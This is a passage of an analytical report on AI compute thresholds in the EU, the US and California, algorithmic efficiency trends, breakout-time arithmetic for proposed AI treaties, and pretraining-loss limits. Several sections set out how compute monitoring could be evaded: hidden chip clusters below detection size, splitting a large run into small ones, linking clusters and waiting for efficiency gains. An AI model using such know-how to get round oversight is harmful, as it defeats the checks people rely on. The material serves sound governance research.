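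In the EU, a general-purpose model above the line is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but the provider can try to show that it does not pose a systemic risk. The American order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had a second line at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This was a thousandth of the order's general threshold, evidently because its drafters thought biological models could be dangerous with far less computing.

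California's law has two tiers. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified one, according to the National Law Review. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no specific standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

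*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the same 10^26 figure for New York. Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the California law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. A badly placed line does limited harm in such a law. If it is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, the public misses some reports. The line's placement would matter more under recommendations that California's governor released in November 2026. These proposals, which are not yet law, include mandatory standards, independent testing, a power to order emergency shutdowns and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's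 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of compute thresholds, that regulators should use them to find models that might be risky, not to decide what precautions a model needs. A developer who crosses the threshold would notify the regulator. Testing and risk assessment would follow and help determine the precautions. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the threshold and supplement it with other measures.

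A filter of this kind can catch many harmless models without much harm, because testing will clear them. Missing dangerous models is much worse, because they may never be tested. Kemp's group sees the same kind of error in the 20 percent enrichment line, which doesn't catch HALEU.

California's legislators had similar practical aims. Officials reviewing the law's definitions must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking those figures. Unlike a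 cylinder of uranium, which an inspector can weigh, a finished model carries no reliable record of how many operations went into it.

### Sixfold a year

Algorithmic progress, the steady fall in the compute needed for a given ability, is hard to measure over long periods because the best models often answer nearly everything on a test correctly within a year or two of its release. After that, their scores no longer reflect improvement.

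Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting many tests on one scale. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests, giving each AI model an ability and each test a difficulty. An AI model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

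They then related ability to compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount that ability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used families of Llama models that Meta had trained in different sizes by the same recipe, so that differences within a family came from compute and not from better methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and ability stays the same, the compute required falls each year by a factor of

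e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The figure is very uncertain, mainly because only three families had enough data to estimate k. Two imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the highest results but had no strong reason to leave them out. When they followed the models with the best methods rather than the most capable ones, they got ninefold. An earlier estimate by Ho and others was about threefold.

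The table applies these rates to the American threshold, giving the compute that would match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |
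| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

At the central rate of sixfold a year, the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 216 (6 × 6 × 6) in three years, from 10^26 operations to about 5 × 10^23. A job that takes 100,000 H100 chips 29 days would then need about 460 chips for the same 29 days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, its cost would drop from about $174 million to $800,000. An equivalent change for uranium would cut the work needed for a kilogram of weapon-grade material from 202 SWU to less than one.

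This arithmetic assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which may not be true. The Transformer, which nearly all large language models now use, had a bigger advantage over the older design it replaced when developers used more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an improvement reduces the compute needed by 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test whether gains depend on scale in this way.

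If much of the progress is like that, a small group training with 5 × 10^23 operations in 2029 will get less than the table suggests. This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts about small groups, but it applies much less to the large developers that the present laws are meant to cover, because they train at the scales where these improvements work best.

### Anthropic's disclosure

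On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the most direct evidence so far that the American threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer captures some leading models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) was a reply to an OpenAI proposal to set limits by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training.

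*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes post-training, which matters because California counts post-training too. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26.

Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth of ability in recent years. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, as 机器之心 reports. Compute would still matter a great deal, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But a company can use an enormous amount of it on research and still train the final model with a modest amount.

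However, Anthropic had predicted in March 2025 that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a note posted by Willison (2025). It said that Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Some later models may well have been much bigger, which is consistent with "most". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models could have exceeded 10^26.

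Nesov's reply also shows how hard it is for even an informed outsider to estimate these totals. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them had probably stayed below the legal line of 10^26.

Under California's law, one model above the 10^26 line makes a company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must have a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a record-setting model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not need one. A developer that kept every run below the line would not be covered by the law at all. As a first filter, the line therefore now misses some of the models it most needs to cover.

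### Would less computing slow the research?

Better methods also come from experiments that use compute, so a strict enough limit might slow the drift. Barnett (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

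The totals were often tiny. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, 2.5 million times less than 10^26, and ran on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. They could have developed about half of those on the list if limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s.

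Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of proving that an idea holds up at scale, so developing these methods took more compute than the results show. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and under a cap they could have used less. The list covers only pretraining methods that appeared in open models.

Compute requirements have also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap near that level might then slow progress. Barnett supports slowing AI development but concludes that compute caps alone would not do it. The compute thresholds now in law are far weaker than the caps he studied, because they don't limit how much research anyone can do.

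### Compute outside the training run

The total for one training run also leaves out several things that make a model more capable.

Post-training can add a lot of ability for the compute it uses. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these developments caused the speedup, but it fits the general pattern that models with similar pretraining can differ greatly after post-training.

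In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, giving it some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the training compute. A regulator who counts only the small model's training will undercount the compute behind that ability. Adding the large model's training would correct this, but then one large run would put hundreds of small models over the line. Synthetic data, which a developer generates with one model to train another, raises the same problem. Epoch AI notes that rules often fail to account for the compute behind these methods.

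Users can also make an AI system more capable after training by paying for more computing, whereas stored uranium stays at the same enrichment level however much money its owner has. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing on each one. This extra computing does not add to the training total.

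### A computing limit that kept rising

The United States tried to draw a line by computing power in the 1990s, when it controlled exports of fast computers that other countries could use to design weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, sellers needed a licence to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 to a civilian one, in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

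Ordinary products soon reached these speeds. In 1999 an Apple advertisement showed a desktop computer surrounded by tanks, because the computer was fast enough to fall under the controls. The Clinton administration raised the limits that year and several times afterwards, to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. The Bush administration raised them to 190,000 in 2002, 95 times the 1996 military limit.

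MTOPS was also becoming less useful as a unit. Congress's auditors reported in 2000 that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than a controlled one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave more weight to the specialised processors in some supercomputers. The change was meant to help the limit better separate those supercomputers from ordinary machines.

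Each increase kept the limit near the top of the market. This made sense by itself, since there was little point in controlling computers that any shop could sell. But each increase also ended controls on the computers below the new limit, and a 2,000 MTOPS computer was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as in 1996.

### Revising the number

Governments can revise a threshold, though, and the present laws provide for this. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Yearly revision may be good enough for a law that only requires reports. If the drift is sixfold a year, the line would be off by a factor of about six just before each update, plus any further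 drift while legislators considered the recommendation.

It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down. Export officials only had to deal with faster hardware, which always pushed their limit up. AI developers are using better methods as well as more chips. As they buy more computing, more models cross any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let capable models stay under it.

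*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who want the EU to raise its training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for the opposite change in the United States, lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25.

The disagreement comes from two different aims. A government that wants reports from the few leading developers should move the line with the frontier. One that wants to mark a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering the line as methods improve. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress at the central rate. After three years the line would have to be near 5 × 10^23, not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At $800,000 a run, many companies and universities could cross it. Asking all of them for a short notification might be workable, but putting each of their models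 through a full safety evaluation probably would not be.

Regulators would also need to know how far to move the line, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. Over three years, ninefold annual progress compounds to 27 times as much as threefold annual progress. Anthropic published its figures voluntarily, and they surprised people who follow the subject closely.

California's revenue test avoids part of the problem, because a company that earns more than $500 million a year is still large even if its methods become more efficient. The test currently applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute line. Legislators could apply it to AI developers based on revenue alone, so that the biggest companies would still have to report even if none of them trained another model above 10^26 operations. This change would not cover a small group that had learned to build the same model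 cheaply.

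## Capping computing capacity and calculating an AI breakout time

A cap on training compute limits the size of a training run but not the amount of hardware a company may own. A company with a very large data centre could respect a low cap for years and then exceed it within a day. The Iran deal closed a similar gap by limiting the number of centrifuges and the uranium stockpile as well as the enrichment level. Several draft agreements on AI would likewise restrict both the computing power anyone may assemble and the amount anyone may use to train a model. Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, because they doubt that anyone could control it.

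### Four sets of numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements. Four set numerical limits, including one that Koopmanschap helped write. The table adds the approximate number of H100 chips that each speed represents.

| Proposal | Largest training run | Fastest permitted system | Where monitoring or licensing starts |
|---|---|---|---|
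| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | No cap inside monitored data centres | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The strictest limits come from MIRI, the institute where Barnett studied compute caps. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They would therefore ban training above a limit slightly below the compute used for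 good models from mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times as much compute as the limit would allow.

MIRI chose its lower limits for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists would not exceed that limit by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but this limit might stop anyone from improving them much.

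In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, expanded in 2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed capping training runs at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any run had used at the time. A second cap limits how much computing per second can go into a running model's output. The two caps are meant as a last barrier against runaway superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that caps this high would probably not prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society, and would use legal liability and licensing to address that risk.

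*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) uses the same total but a speed limit one-tenth as high. According to Aguirre, this plan would channel all the most advanced AI development through a single international body.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) take their 10^25 FLOP threshold from existing regulatory proposals, where it triggers closer scrutiny. They prefer a compute limit to safety tests because tests cannot find dangers that nobody thought to look for. That is a reason to limit compute, but not to ban training above a figure that regulators chose for reporting rules.

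Such numbers become outdated quickly. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as "around the size of ChatGPT". MIRI chose the same number two years later, when it was only slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art.

### From a cap to a time

The breakout formula for uranium has an AI version, with operations in place of separative work:

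AI breakout time = forbidden total in FLOP ÷ permitted speed in FLOP/s

With chips running at full speed, this gives:

Miotti and colleagues: 10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years

Aguirre: 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

MIRI, for 16 unmonitored H100s: 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2 years

The speed cap covers running a model but not training one, so Aguirre's result of 116 days applies only if governments also hold training clusters to that speed.

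The licensing thresholds in the table have the same ratio of total computation to speed as the bans. A cluster running at Miotti's licensing speed would take 3.2 years to reach the licensing total, and one running at Aguirre's would take 116 days. Aguirre notes that the licensing thresholds correspond to several months of computing. Both proposals therefore seem to match their speeds to their totals, much as the American negotiators matched centrifuges to a stockpile. Al Ramiah's group sets no speed limit, though it mentions 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure that regulators have used for clusters. A cluster that fast would reach the group's 10^25 FLOP ceiling in 28 hours.

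At a more realistic 40 percent of top speed, 3.2 years becomes 7.9 years and 116 days becomes nine and a half months. Lower numerical precision shortens these times. MIRI's figure of two years assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed, which equals the full 16-bit speed used above. If the operators could reach full 8-bit speed, they would need one year.

MIRI's two-year figure also applies only to chips outside the monitored data centres. The draft doesn't limit the size of the monitored centres, and 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that breakout would be too quick while the chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But that would also end most present uses of AI, which the draft tries to preserve.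 The plan instead relies on inspectors inside the data centres and on governments that are ready to act. It gathers chips into fewer places partly so that others could disable them. The Iran nuclear deal made a similar compromise by allowing some enrichment, but it provided about a year of warning.

A speed limit on each cluster also fails if a developer can combine several. Five linked clusters at Miotti's limit would cut the time from 3.2 years to less than eight months. Developers once needed extremely fast connections between chips to train a large model, which made distant clusters difficult to combine. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research that reduced the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar results. MIRI's definition counts chips as one cluster whenever they work on a job together, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips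 were working together.

### A sixfold gain every year

These times are for reaching a fixed number of operations, but the agreements are meant to prevent a level of ability, which takes fewer operations to reach each year. The next table shows how long a cluster at each limit would need to match the ability that the forbidden total could have produced when the agreement began. It uses the central estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

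| Limit | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues, 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 6 months | 1 month |
| Aguirre, 10^20 FLOP/s | 116 days | 19 days | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s | 2 years | 4 months | 3 weeks |

At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, Miotti's 3.2 years would fall to 13 months after one year and to 4 months after two.

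Even on the agreement's first day, 3.2 years overstates the protection. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer would finish sooner by waiting about a year to start. The run would then take less than seven months, so the model would be ready about 18 months after the agreement began.

The developer might not have to break any rule, either. After a year, the model that once needed 10^27 FLOP would need only 1.7 × 10^26, well within the cap. A country racing for a bomb has to exceed its enrichment limit at some point, and inspectors can watch for that, but an AI developer who waited could reach the dangerous level of ability without exceeding the cap. Inspectors would then have no violation to report, unless the parties had already lowered the cap.

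Uranium has no equivalent drift, because the work needed for one bomb, about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, does not fall from year to year. Better centrifuges do shorten breakout time. If Iran had replaced the 5,060 IR-1s permitted under the deal with the same number of IR-2ms, its breakout time would have fallen from 11.6 months to about three. But negotiators can address this by restricting the type of machine or capping total output in SWU.

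A limit in FLOP/s already has that advantage, since it applies equally to ten fast chips or a hundred slow ones. Its weakness is that the total on top of the fraction keeps shrinking. To hold Miotti's 3.2 years constant against a sixfold annual gain, governments would have to reduce the largest permitted cluster from about 10,000 H100s to 1,700 after one year and 280 after two. Owners of clusters at the limit would have to disconnect five-sixths of their chips every year, whereas Iran did not have to keep dismantling centrifuges to hold its breakout time constant.

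### Chips that nobody has declared

All these times assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three parts: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images detected every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

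Electricity records have the same limitation. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most unhidden sites with at least 10,000 H100s. They do not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure depends on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

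Aguirre's speed limit is thus in the range where a violation would be hard to hide, Miotti's is at the edge of that range, and MIRI's limit of 16 chips is far below it. Scher and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether governments could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. This matters a great deal for their two-year figure, because at 40 percent of top speed a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and one of 10,000 would take three days. A low cap on training makes the search harder because even a small undiscovered site can exceed the cap quickly.

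Chips already sold are AI's closest equivalent to an undeclared stock. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The sites it had located held only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Regulators would begin with a gap in their count much like the one in the IAEA's count of Iran's centrifuges.

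MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. Scher's group argues that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, whatever their share of the world total. Some people argue that old chips hardly matter because new production will soon dwarf them, but a secret project with 10,000 chips is no less capable when a million others are under inspection. The danger falls a little over time because AI chips typically last only a few years, but better methods would make each surviving chip more useful to a secret project.

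New chips are much easier to track because so few companies make them. Inspectors could count them at the factory and follow them to a declared data centre. MIRI's draft would halt production wherever inspectors could not do this. It would also let the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large surplus, leave the agreement and train a forbidden model soon after. The Iran deal restricted centrifuge manufacture for a similar reason.

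### What known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling hardware. Site inspections, power measurements and cloud companies' billing records can be used now. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

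Chips that report their own use would be the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's instruments on enrichment lines. Aguirre proposes that large clusters should need regular electronic permission to keep running, and says today's chips already have the hardware for a first version. H100s contain counters that track operations, but the chip's designers intended the counters for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Their readings may be adequate for checking a company that has agreed to cooperate, but they are weak evidence of what a government determined to cheat is doing.

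*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that more secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Methods for proving after the fact how a developer trained a model also need more research.

A simpler scheme gives each chip a budget of operations, after which its owner must obtain a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that manufacturers might be able to add this to existing chips within a year through a software update, but that it would be easy to tamper with. A budget for each chip also cannot reveal a large training run divided into small pieces. In theory, a developer could have presented the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, each exactly at MIRI's monitoring line.

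If these methods fail, inspectors can have the power cut, and they can confirm that a chip is off even if they cannot tell what it computes when it is on. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes known data centres controllable in the worst case. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and a government might refuse to switch off hardware that its businesses depend on.

### How the limits could keep up

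The proposers know that their numbers will go out of date, and all would allow changes. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body alter a threshold at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto it. The two rivals would therefore have to agree repeatedly on stricter limits, each time at a cost to their own companies.

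Regulators would also need to know how far to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving new models a broad set of tests and lowering the limit whenever one matches an earlier model's scores with less compute. This would track progress that regulators can see but miss any method that a secret project kept to itself.

An older study found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. Aguirre acknowledged that if the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Estimates of the rate for language models are higher.

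MIRI would try to stop the drift itself by banning research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no alternative. If methods kept improving threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not think governments should monitor those. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of normal progress at once. A completely different way of building AI might need so few chips that chip limits would not help much.

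Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that every monitored training run used only methods on an approved list. These are reasonable measures against a large company that wants to use a new method openly. A small secret team would be harder to catch, since a quarter of the innovations Barnett examined needed almost no computing to develop. The Iran deal restricted centrifuge research too, but inspectors could look for test machines.

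Limits on hardware might slow the research even without a ban on it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which methods improve because researchers have ever more computing for experiments. In the model, halving the growth of that computing also halves the rate at which methods improve in the long run. If an agreement stopped that growth completely, the yearly gain would gradually shrink, and the table above would be too pessimistic. The paper reports some support for part of the model from two families of AI models but does not treat it as decisive. The model also assumes that computing is the bottleneck, which excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up the research by doing more of it themselves.

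The four agreements would differ in how much they hold back research. According to Barnett, if past trends continue, by 2028 it will take about 1,000 H100s to develop a typical new training method. Miotti's speed limit allows ten times that many in one cluster and Aguirre's allows a hundred times as many, so neither would hold back much research, but MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips might.

The remaining defence is a large safety margin. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That margin lasts about 13 months if methods improve threefold a year and about eight months if they improve sixfold. The draft started from the methods of August 2025, so the margin would be gone by December 2026 at either rate. A developer who stayed within the limit could now probably match DeepSeek-V3. The draft warned that this would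 happen before any agreement took effect, and its numbers would need to be lowered before anyone signed it.

### Reactions to Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that most of its models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP made the margins look smaller still. Within a day, backslashN wrote on the forum LessWrong that this was "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. One of them, Plan A, would make improvements in methods public, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN suspected that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough, or might be soon. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

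The two proposals with a cap of 10^27 FLOP fare worst, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took a tenth of that or less and would have been allowed. MIRI's much lower ban would still have covered any of them that took more than 10^24 FLOP.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect on agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods developed since then might reduce this about threefold, to 10^26. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would need almost ten months to do that much computation at 40 percent of top speed. After one more year, with methods six times as efficient, it would need seven weeks.

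## Drawing the line by what a model can do

Limits on computing go out of date because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer operations. A limit on what a model can do would not have this problem. If a developer reached a dangerous ability with a sixth of the compute, a good enough test would still find it. Regulators could measure how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, how much it speeds up AI research, or how independently it can act across many kinds of work.

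### Pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well the company's models predict text, and proposed "common limits" based on this and other measurements. According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out.

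The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the right tokens 50, 25 and 80 percent in three successive predictions:

−ln 0.50 = 0.69

−ln 0.25 = 1.39

−ln 0.80 = 0.22

The average loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

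OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 48 percent for the unreleased model.

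Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI may reach that range soon. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

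Loss has several advantages as a measure for drawing the line. It sums up broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling even after models can answer nearly every question on ordinary tests correctly. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may carry more risk. It also reflects better methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture.

But nobody can look up what a model with a given loss can do, whereas physicists know what 90 percent uranium can do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The shape of OpenAI's curve is also in some doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text.

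Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a 25 percent chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50 percent chance, its average loss per token is 0.69, half as much for an equally good prediction. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Testers could probably solve this problem by using the same text for every model and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

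### Where loss and ability part

On December 4 Kaplan answered with Anthropic's loss curve. Its models' loss, measured on the company's own scale, fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The ability scores in the table come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. 机器之心 supplies the figures. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

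| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had improved o1 and o3 mainly through reinforcement learning, which came after the stage that loss measures, so the limit would not have captured those gains.

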